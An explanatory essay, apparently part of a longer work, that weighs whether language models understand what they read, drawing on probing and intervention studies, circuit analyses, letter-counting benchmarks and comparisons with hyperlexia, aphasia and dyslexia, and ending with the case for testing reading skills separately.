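Those who think language models form meanings from text cite research on colour. In one study, a model trained only on text had learned much of how colours relate to one another. In another, models needed only a few examples linking words to actual colours to match the rest of their colour words correctly. The need for any examples supports Bender and Koller, since the relations between words had not determined which colour each word referred to. But a few examples were enough only because the models had already learned most of how colours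 relate to one another.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role theory traditionally requires sensitivity to what follows from a statement and to how concepts combine, as well as knowledge of which words are similar. A system might place "stamp" close to "letter" and still fail to infer that a letter without a stamp may not arrive. Under this theory, tests with altered texts are relevant to meaning because they check whether a model draws the right inferences.

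Piantadosi and Hill treat reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, as one part of the meaning of some words. The octopus lacks that part of the meaning of "coconut" but may have others. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that models have everything people have. In their view, meaning comes in degrees. For example, "water" meant something before anyone knew its chemical composition.

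### Reference through other speakers

Other critics accept that words must refer to things but deny that each speaker needs direct contact with those things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example of someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech. When this person says "elm", the word still refers to elms, because other people in the community can tell the trees apart. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Mandelkern and Linzen extend this idea to language models, whose words might get their reference from the community that wrote the training text.

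Inherited reference would answer the octopus argument only in part. A person who says "elm" belongs to a community of speakers and means to use the word as they do, but it is disputed whether a model does anything similar. Inherited reference also requires so little knowledge that someone can refer to elms without being able to follow a paragraph about them, so it would not show that a model understands what it reads.

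Researchers have not settled whether language models form meanings from text. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Training on images and feedback

The second premise no longer describes most leading models, because developers also train them on images and feedback. Images give a model something outside language to connect with words, and feedback can too. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the text of computer programs, without seeing what the programs do, would not learn how to run them. Developers now often train a model by running the programs it writes and rewarding it when the results are correct.

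Human ratings provide a less direct link. Raters tend to prefer answers that do what they wanted, so their ratings contain information about what people intend, which Bender and Koller count as meaning. But raters may also reward an answer that only sounds right.

A model given this information may not use it. Xie and Alanwar cite several studies in which models that accept images often answered questions without using the image, much as other models answer reading questions without the passage. They also tested models that control robots. In some training scenes the layout showed which task to do, so the model could ignore the written instruction. In others only the instruction identified the task. One model trained on both kinds of scene followed the instruction in 98 per cent of trials where only the instruction identified the task, but in none where the layout indicated a different task.

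The robot model learned to connect words with actions only where no easier method worked. Images and feedback therefore remove an objection in principle, but researchers still have to test whether a particular model relies on them.

### How a probe works

*Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a reply by Ellie Pavlick, who argues that researchers should study what models represent internally rather than decide the question by thought experiment. Researchers can study these representations with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity.

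A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Suppose researchers want to know whether this activity records that a box in a story is empty. They run the model on thousands of short stories, save the numbers from one layer and label each story "empty" or "full". The simplest probe multiplies each number (h) by a weight (w) and adds up the results:

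score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A score above zero means "empty". Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the probe classifies most of the stories correctly, and the researchers then test it on new stories.

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to test, so it needs controls. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) trained a probe on the activity of a small model to distinguish real words, pronounceable nonwords and unpronounceable strings. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. With the labels shuffled, a probe was right only 35 per cent of the time, so it could not fit just any set of labels. The probe might have been detecting the number of tokens, since unpronounceable strings tend to break into more of them, but it still separated real words from scrambled ones 87 per cent of the time when both had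 the same number.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal activity. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child does not use those bones to say how old they are. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activity and check how the output changes. If they replace the pattern for "full" with the pattern for "empty" and the model continues the story as though the box were empty, that activity helped to produce the continuation.

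### Objects, board games and a two-step answer

In 2021 Li, Nye and Andreas probed and altered the internal activity of language models that read short texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Their probes could often recover what each beaker contained after a series of actions, although the text gave only the starting contents and the actions. The researchers then took activity from a text in which one beaker had been emptied and inserted it into the processing of a text in which a different beaker had been emptied. The models mostly continued the text as if both beakers were empty, a situation neither text described.

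Some tests of this kind are easier than they look. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used texts such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". A model can find the earlier mention of Box F and copy the object next to it. The beaker texts require more than copying, because the model has to work out how an action changes the contents.

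Another group, led by Kenneth Li, trained a small model on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The model never saw a board or the rules, but almost all the moves it learned to propose were legal. From the model's internal activity, a probe could identify what was on each square with less than 2 per cent error, compared with about 25 per cent for an untrained network. When the researchers changed this activity so that the probe read a disc as the other colour, the model proposed moves that suited the altered board. This worked even for boards that could not occur in a real game, so the model could not simply have memorised which moves follow which.

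Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes. The experiment shows that learning to predict the next token can lead a network to represent a situation it has never observed, but it does not show how often this happens with language.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic traced a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot already in public use. The model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Using a simplified copy of the network, the researchers found that "Dallas" activated a group of features associated with Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

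The sentence never mentioned Texas, so the model supplied the intermediate step itself. The researchers also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut and the two-step route both contributed to the answer. A correct answer alone could not have revealed this. However, the simplified copy does not behave exactly like the original, and the researchers say the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

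This experiment is more convincing than one in which a change merely makes the model answer wrongly. Many kinds of damage can do that, but few would make the model predict "Sacramento", the capital of the state the researchers substituted.

Bender and Koller could accept all these results and still deny that the models have meaning, because none of the experiments connects "Texas" with the actual place. Under conceptual role theory, however, the results are the right kind of evidence, because a concept affects the answer through its relations to other concepts. The results also count against the claim by Dentella and colleagues that models only approximate the surface statistics of language.

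### Form and wider understanding

A model might use different parts for the form of language and for everything else. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald et al. (2023) distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to understand and use language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and a grasp of the situation and of other people. For example, completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" requires formal competence, while completing "France, whose capital is" with "Paris" requires functional competence.

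Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction between formal and functional competence on brain research. Some brain areas respond to sentences but not to arithmetic or music, and some people with severe language loss after a brain injury can still calculate and reason. Other neuroscientists dispute how sharp the division is. Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were surprisingly good at formal competence but unreliable at functional competence, and suggested that models might need parts specialised for formal competence in order to use language as people do. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but that improvement does not show whether they have such parts.

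In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain research to look for units in language models that respond selectively to language. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 lists of nonwords, and identified the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Then they set the activity of the most selective 1 per cent to zero in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", the altered models shown in the paper produced fragments or repeated syllables. When the same number of random units were switched off instead, most of these models still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Switching off only the most selective 0.125 per cent of units, about 160 in one model, lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

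Hanna and colleagues doubt that these units form a language network. A unit's activity is rarely zero in a working model, so setting it to zero can disrupt later layers whatever the unit normally does. A few units are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and even slight changes to them can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the search found such units. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by how consistently their activity differed between sentences and nonwords, so a highly active unit would not automatically come first. But the random units they used for comparison are a weak control unless they include equally active ones.

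Switching off units found by more specific searches has had smaller effects. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes units that respond to particular grammatical patterns. Switching off the top 1 per cent of units for a pattern reduced performance on it by 7.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. These units evidently contribute to the ability, but most of it remained without them.

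Hanna and colleagues used a different method on five models. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that can do the task almost as well as the whole model. They kept the circuit's activity intact and replaced everything else with activity from a similar text that has a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". They measured how much of the model's performance remained:

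F = (circuit − replaced) / (whole model − replaced)

Suppose the whole model gives plural verbs 0.80 more probability than singular ones, a score of 0.80. With all its activity replaced, it gives singular verbs 0.70 more, a score of −0.70. If the circuit alone scores 0.575, then F = (0.575 + 0.70) / (0.80 + 0.70) = 0.85, the minimum that Hanna and colleagues required.

Researchers found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks, then measured how many connections each pair of circuits shared and how well each circuit could do the other's task. The table gives the median results. A score of 1 would mean identical circuits on the first measure and full performance on the second.

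| Pair of tasks | Connections in common | Performance on the other's task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit does which task |

The circuits for formal tasks had little in common, so the models do not seem to have a single region for grammar. But a circuit did better on another task of the same kind than on a task of the other kind. The scores were all low, though the pattern was clearer when the researchers compared whole components or individual units instead of connections. This is modest evidence that form and wider understanding depend on partly different mechanisms.

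### Whether a model could show a hyperlexia-like pattern

A language model does not read aloud, so it cannot reproduce hyperlexia. The nearest equivalent would be a model that still writes fluent, grammatical text after researchers have disabled its ability to answer questions about a text's meaning.

Disabling the language-selective units has nearly the opposite effect. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without these units cannot understand its input, and so cannot do any task presented in words. They also searched for units specialised for reasoning or for understanding other people's beliefs. Switching off the reasoning units did more harm than switching off random units in only three of ten models, and switching off the belief units did so in only four of ten. To show a hyperlexia-like pattern, those models would also have to keep their fluency and grammar.

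*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examines aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury or disease. People with one type, Wernicke's aphasia, often speak fluently but are hard to follow. The researchers fed 11 models transcripts of people retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a sandwich. They subtracted each model's average activity for speakers without aphasia from its average for speakers with Wernicke's aphasia, then added the difference to the model's activity as it generated text. At least one of two experts judged 58 per cent of the resulting texts from seven of the models to resemble Wernicke's aphasia. Some were fluent but irrelevant to the request.

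A fluent but irrelevant story is still weak evidence that a model has lost comprehension. The added activity might change what the model writes without affecting its comprehension. The researchers did give comprehension questions to models they had damaged in another way, by switching off some of the components that pass information between tokens. The median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition items fell from 8.5 to 4. Because the score combines both skills, it cannot show whether one survived. The damage also impaired general knowledge, typically reducing the probability of the correct answer to about 41 per cent of its original value.

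The same study shows how easily the results of an intervention can be misread. When the researchers removed the activity associated with aphasia from the damaged models, the aphasia-like output disappeared in 53 of 54 cases. But 52 of the new outputs were garbled, and removing activity at random eliminated the aphasia-like output almost as often. Without the random comparison, the researchers might have concluded that they had found the cause.

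Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They damaged five small models in many places, then scored the models' output and 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia for the same symptoms. Every symptom appeared in the models, but in combinations largely unlike those in people. They treat the damage as a stress test, which does not necessarily show what the damaged part normally does.

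The choice of scores can also rule out a dissociation before the experiment begins. Saldaña Ulloa tried to separate comprehension from production in small models. A model passed the production test if the correct word was its most probable next word, and the comprehension test if it gave that word a higher probability than one wrong alternative. Any model that passed the production test therefore had to pass the comprehension test, because the most probable word is more probable than any alternative. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the test after finding that two redesigned versions had related problems.

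A better experiment would use different texts to test fluency and understanding. Researchers could disable the parts that a model uses to track objects or draw inferences, then check whether it still writes fluently and tells grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For comparison, they would also need to disable equally active parts elsewhere in the model.

None of these experiments has produced a clear hyperlexia-like dissociation, but one may be easier to produce in a model designed with separate parts. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi and colleagues divided a model into four modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Disabling a module substantially lowered scores on benchmarks that depend on its speciality. If such a model kept its grammar but could no longer follow a story, that would show that the two abilities can be separated in a network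 designed to separate them, but not that they are separate in an ordinary language model.

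## Where the comparison between hyperlexic readers and language models fails

The ordinary models tested on benchmarks differ from hyperlexic readers in most of the ways that matter for interpreting a score. This would still be true even if researchers one day deliberately damaged a model so that it lost comprehension but kept its fluency.

| | Hyperlexic reader | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Printed words on a page or screen | Tokens and, for many models, images |
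| Skill shown | Reading words aloud | Answering questions about a text |
| Test that exposes the gap | Questions about a passage the child has just read | The same questions with the passage removed or altered |
| Independent check | Understanding of speech | None that avoids what the model learned from text |
| Course over time | One person's skills develop over years, while other children catch up in word reading | Developers replace one network with another, often within months |

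The difference in the last row affects how long a result stays useful. A child's reading at four helps explain the same child's reading at ten, because early skills shape later ones. But a result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about GPT-5, which is a different network.

### Letters and tokens

Hyperlexic children are advanced at turning print into speech, a step language models don't have. A chatbot with a voice can speak its answer, but it doesn't need the sound of a passage to answer questions about it. It also receives text as tokens, which don't show the individual letters in a word such as "strawberry".

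For several years, chatbots could summarise an article and still miscount the r's in "strawberry". *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, most of them from 2024, on strings of four to ten characters. On average, the models correctly counted a given letter 77 per cent of the time, but correctly located its last occurrence only 32 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did best, at 89 and 63 per cent. It was also among the models that correctly defined 94 per cent of the concepts in the study by Mancoridis and colleagues. This pattern is closer to the reverse of hyperlexia, since hyperlexic children are usually much better at reading words than at understanding them.

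The models had some information about spelling. Uzan and Pinter cite research in which probes recovered letters from a model's internal representation of a token. But models were worse at locating a letter inside a long token, which suggests that long tokens obscure the order of their letters.

Models that reason before answering can get around this by writing a word out letter by letter and then working from the separate letters, as *SubTokenTest* (2026) describes. The paper also reports that accuracy fell sharply when the researchers made OpenAI's o4-mini reason less.

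By late 2026, even fairly small models could do simple letter tasks. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight publicly downloadable models in *SyntaxBench*. Four of the tasks were to count the characters in a string, check whether it contained a letter, recognise a palindrome and pick the longest of several strings. Among the larger models, 25 of 32 scores on these tasks were at least 90 per cent.

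The way text was split into tokens still made a difference. The researchers compared English words with random strings of the same length, which break into more and shorter tokens. The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference, whereas they should have been harder if unfamiliarity were the problem.

The models almost always failed to copy the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, and the best score was 6.75 per cent. This is not a very natural test of reading, because a person would also have to count hundreds of characters and would probably lose their place.

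Other results from the past year show how uneven the skill remains:

- *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models in November 2025 answered the "strawberry" question correctly but could fail if the word had an extra r. The researchers suspect that developers had trained the models on the original question. Their examples are a selection of failures, so they cannot show how often models fail.
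- *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how many repeated characters a model could count. Claude Fable 5 was almost always exact up to 317, then failed abruptly. Another model could count to 89 when commas separated the characters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did.

It would hardly matter to a person counting the same characters which sign separated them. These failures concern the form in which a model receives text and don't show that it misunderstands the content.

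### No equivalent of listening

A listening test checks a hyperlexic child's comprehension without print. It separates comprehension from reading less completely for a child such as A., who learned most of his vocabulary from print, but even he has heard people talk all his life.

A tester could play a recording to a model that accepts sound. If software first transcribes the recording, the model receives much the same tokens as in the reading test, so the listening test only repeats it. If the model processes the sound directly, it can still use what it learned from text, including memorised answers and clues in the wording of questions. Both scores could then be too high for the same reason.

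A tester cannot use the simple view of reading to work out why a language model got a particular result, because the model has no decoding score and no separate measure of language comprehension like the one a listening test gives for human readers. Researchers instead withhold passages, alter them or probe the model's internal activity. Each method can rule out particular explanations of a high score, but none provides that separate measure of comprehension.

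### Opposite results on comprehension questions

TYH, a child who read characters aloud very well, scored three standard deviations below average at understanding paragraphs. Most of the models tested on *OKBench* did well on this kind of test, getting nearly every question right about news articles they had not seen before.

Calling a high-scoring model hyperlexic implies that its score is misleading and that better questions would expose a failure. This was true of BERT, which failed once researchers removed the shortcuts from the test questions. But the evidence against BERT was its failure on the new questions, and comparing it to a hyperlexic child would not have added to that evidence.

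The scores are also likely to be wrong in opposite directions, since a child's low score may understate comprehension and a model's high score may overstate it. It is reasonable to suspect that a model's fluent answer reflects little understanding until further tests show otherwise. Someone who applied the same suspicion to a child who reads aloud but rarely speaks could easily miss what the child understands.

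### Experience of the world

Paul, the four-year-old in London, could read "I am on the slide" aloud, and the researchers had photographs of him at play. He may not have connected the written words with what he had done, but he had experienced what they described. A model, by contrast, has an enormous amount of text about slides but no experience of them.

Language models also train on far more language than children encounter. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Developers train models such as Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion words, 150,000 times as many, which would take the child 1.8 million years to encounter at the same rate. A child with limited language may also get much less from the words they hear.

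These differences call for different remedies. The tablet program that Macdonald and colleagues tried with hyperlexic children connected print with things the children might already recognise. A model already has connections between words. It may link bananas with yellow because people have written about their colour. Oh and Linzen point out that most children probably learn that bananas are yellow by seeing them.

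Training on images narrows the gap, but models still see very differently from people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or matching silhouettes. The best, GPT-5.5, solved nine, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Three people averaged 96 per cent. Without the images, GPT-5.5 solved only two, so the puzzles test what a model gets from a picture. They are weaker evidence about everyday knowledge, since a model that cannot count tangled loops may still recognise a banana.

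### Work that depends on reading

A reading test ends when the model gives an answer. Developers now also use models as agents, which read instructions, files and error messages and then act on them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

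Few of the shortcuts that work on reading tests would help an agent with a long programming task. It has no list of answers to choose from, and its program has to work. If the agent took nothing useful from the instructions and error messages, it would rarely finish.

Models do worse when nobody can check the result automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that works, but rewarding good judgement this way is much harder.

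Mathematics provides a stricter check, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the conjecture through two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, they are:

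determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

A computer can calculate the determinant of an n-by-n grid in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that stays within a fixed power of n.

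Anthropic's proof shows that, for some positive constant c, the number of steps must be at least about

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k × log n). However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k × log n, so no fixed power is enough. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly lower minimum, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI's proof also has a formal version. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher whom 张 quotes, considers the advance far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

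No model could have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody had proved the conjecture. Fluent wording also doesn't help a proof pass a proof checker. These results rule out the claim that language models can only produce plausible text and cannot use its content. Comprehension includes the ability to use what something means, and these models used definitions and known results to prove something new.

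But the results do not answer Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning. That argument concerns how language connects to things outside it, while mathematicians define the permanent entirely through its relations to other mathematical objects. A research model's ability to prove a theorem is also little evidence of what a cheap chatbot that answers immediately can do. Even a very capable model may skim a tenancy agreement and answer from what such agreements usually contain.

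### How people and models predict words

People also predict words as they read, so a model that predicts well might seem to read as they do. Researchers test this by converting the probability (P) that a model gives each word into a measure called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of about one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. People tend to spend longer on words that are harder to predict, so if a model's predictions resemble theirs, its surprisal values should correlate with their reading times.

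In early studies, models that predicted the next word better also matched reading times better. Oh and Linzen report that this relationship has reversed in studies since about 2022. Newer models give high probabilities to words that most readers don't expect. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model might give "Tupelo" a probability of one half. A reader who doesn't know the answer might give it one in a thousand, so a reading time estimated from the model's probability would be much too short for that reader.

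Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch to memory. Models retain far more facts and phrases from training than people do from a lifetime of reading, and they can retrieve any earlier word in a long text. When people reread a passage, they do not speed up as much as they would if they remembered it word for word. People also sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they connect the verb with "table", and models make this mistake much less often.

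The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. Oh and Linzen want experiments that first measure what each reader knows, and then test whether that knowledge accounts for the difference.

Models also fail to predict what people do when a sentence misleads them. The US National Science Foundation article *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* gives the example "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Most readers think the hiker has come across a dog until they reach "was". In sentences like this, people were about 92 per cent more likely to look back from the word that reveals the mistake, but no model predicted an increase of more than 8 per cent. People spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading, while the models predicted at most 29. The models were good at predicting how long people paused on an unexpected word if they then read on.

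The models' weak reaction does not necessarily show poor comprehension. Oh and Linzen suggest that models may react little because they can keep several interpretations open at once. In an earlier study, children with poor comprehension did not slow down after misreading a homograph, apparently because they hadn't noticed the mistake. If Oh and Linzen are right, the children and the models behave alike for nearly opposite reasons.

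### Fluent aphasia

People have compared language models with conditions other than hyperlexia. In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025) begin with a resemblance between chatbots that give fluent but false answers and people with Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is often fluent but hard to follow. They then look for a similarity between the internal workings of the brain and those of the network.

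The researchers treated changing activity as a ball rolling over a landscape of hills and valleys, where each valley is a pattern that the activity tends to settle into. For each person or model, they calculated how long the ball stayed in each valley and how often it moved between valleys. They measured how uneven each set of values was with the Gini coefficient, which is close to 0 when the values are nearly equal and close to 1 when a few are much larger than the rest. Both coefficients were higher in the four models than in people without aphasia. The models differed less clearly from people with what the researchers call receptive aphasia.

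This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Only six people in the study had Wernicke's aphasia, so a real difference could easily go undetected. The other 46 people in the receptive group had conduction aphasia, which mainly affects repeating speech and usually leaves comprehension fairly good. The researchers gave the models random inputs and scanned the people at rest, so they didn't measure either during a comprehension task. The models were also small, and their valleys were deeper than those of any human group.

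Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots and people with aphasia may make errors for different reasons. A chatbot's false answers may come from inaccurate training data, whereas a stroke damages connections that a person already had. Chatbots also usually write more coherently than people with Wernicke's aphasia speak.

Other researchers damage models deliberately. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) suggests that such models could stand in for people with aphasia in some research. That would be useful, because researchers could try thousands of kinds of damage without involving a patient. But the damaged model would have to fail as people do, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would:

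- *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025) points out that ordinary clinical tests assume behaviour that text-only models do not have. It describes the models' deficits as "analogous, but not homologous, to human syndromes".
- Roll and colleagues, who used that battery, warn that people with the same type of aphasia can have very different symptoms. A model can therefore match the diagnosis without resembling many of the people who have it.
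- *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that experts judged the output of some earlier damaged models to be machine garble, such as stray brackets and endless loops. The researchers had to teach their classifier to separate this garble from aphasia.

### Dyslexia

The comparison with dyslexia starts from difficulty with symbols rather than from fluent speech. Freethink's *Are large language models dyslexic?*, by a computer scientist who has dyslexia, discusses a study in which GPT-4o read analogue clocks correctly 8 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6 per cent and Gemini 2.0 about 20 per cent. The writer also finds clocks hard, and suspects that both the models and some dyslexic people store shapes without a fixed viewpoint, so that "b" and "d" become the same symbol.

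This is a vivid account of one person's experience, but a model could misread a clock for many other reasons. These models are also now old. The simple view of reading defines dyslexia as difficulty reading words, which is different from difficulty with left and right.

Language models' trouble with letters also differs from dyslexia, though dyslexia looks like a closer match than hyperlexia because the models miscounted letters while answering questions about content. Weak decoding makes print harder for a dyslexic reader to understand than speech. A model can miscount the letters in a word and still answer every question about the paragraph, because it doesn't need the separate letters to process the text.

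### Clinical labels for machines

These comparisons also face an ethical objection. Calling a faulty chatbot aphasic or hyperlexic uses the name of a human condition for a machine's defect. This can lead people to think that someone who reads or speaks fluently but communicates little has nothing to say. Clinicians and teachers who believed that might stop looking for what the person understands.

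The University of Tokyo announced the study by Watanabe and colleagues in a press release titled *AI overconfidence mirrors human brain condition* (2025). The title implies that aphasia resembles overconfidence, but people with aphasia have difficulty with language, not an inflated belief in their own knowledge. Watanabe is more careful in the text: "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage."

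Researchers can reply that clinical terms describe in detail how language breaks down. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* uses types of aphasia only to classify failures, without assuming that a model has parts corresponding to brain areas. Some people also choose the comparison themselves, such as the dyslexic computer scientist, who applies the label to models without embarrassment and regards dyslexia as partly a gift. But one person's comfort with a label does not show that others accept it, especially when they speak little and have fewer chances to object.

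A clinical label is hard to justify when a plain description would be more informative. "Often fails to locate letters inside long tokens" gives an engineer more information than "dyslexic", and "gives false answers in fluent prose" is clearer than "aphasic". These descriptions also don't use anyone's diagnosis as a criticism. Comparing how psychologists and AI researchers design tests avoids most of the problem, because it doesn't require claiming that a person and a model are alike.

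### Testing the parts separately

Separate tests, which make hyperlexia visible, are just as useful for models, even though a model's abilities divide differently.

Larni and colleagues' results show what a combined score can hide. Their best model averaged 81.8 per cent over six tasks, including the 6.75 per cent for copying text by its position. Its average on the other five was therefore about 97 per cent:

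(6 × 81.8 − 6.75) / 5 = 96.8

How much the weak skill matters depends on the job. Suppose an assistant has to find a clause in a contract, which it does correctly 97 per cent of the time, and then copy the text between two character positions, which it does correctly 6.75 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, it will complete the whole job about 6.5 per cent of the time (0.97 × 0.0675 ≈ 0.065). The average of the two scores, 52 per cent, would be badly misleading. The simple view likewise multiplies decoding by comprehension, because reading requires both.

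Testers could separately measure whether a model finds a stated fact, keeps track of who did what, draws an inference and recognises when the passage doesn't contain the answer. They would need new passages for each skill, and scores from people tested under the same conditions.

A list of checks based on human readers would still miss some of a model's weaknesses. For example, a model may explain a paragraph correctly but miscount the letters in one of its words, and few testers would think to check a human reader for that.
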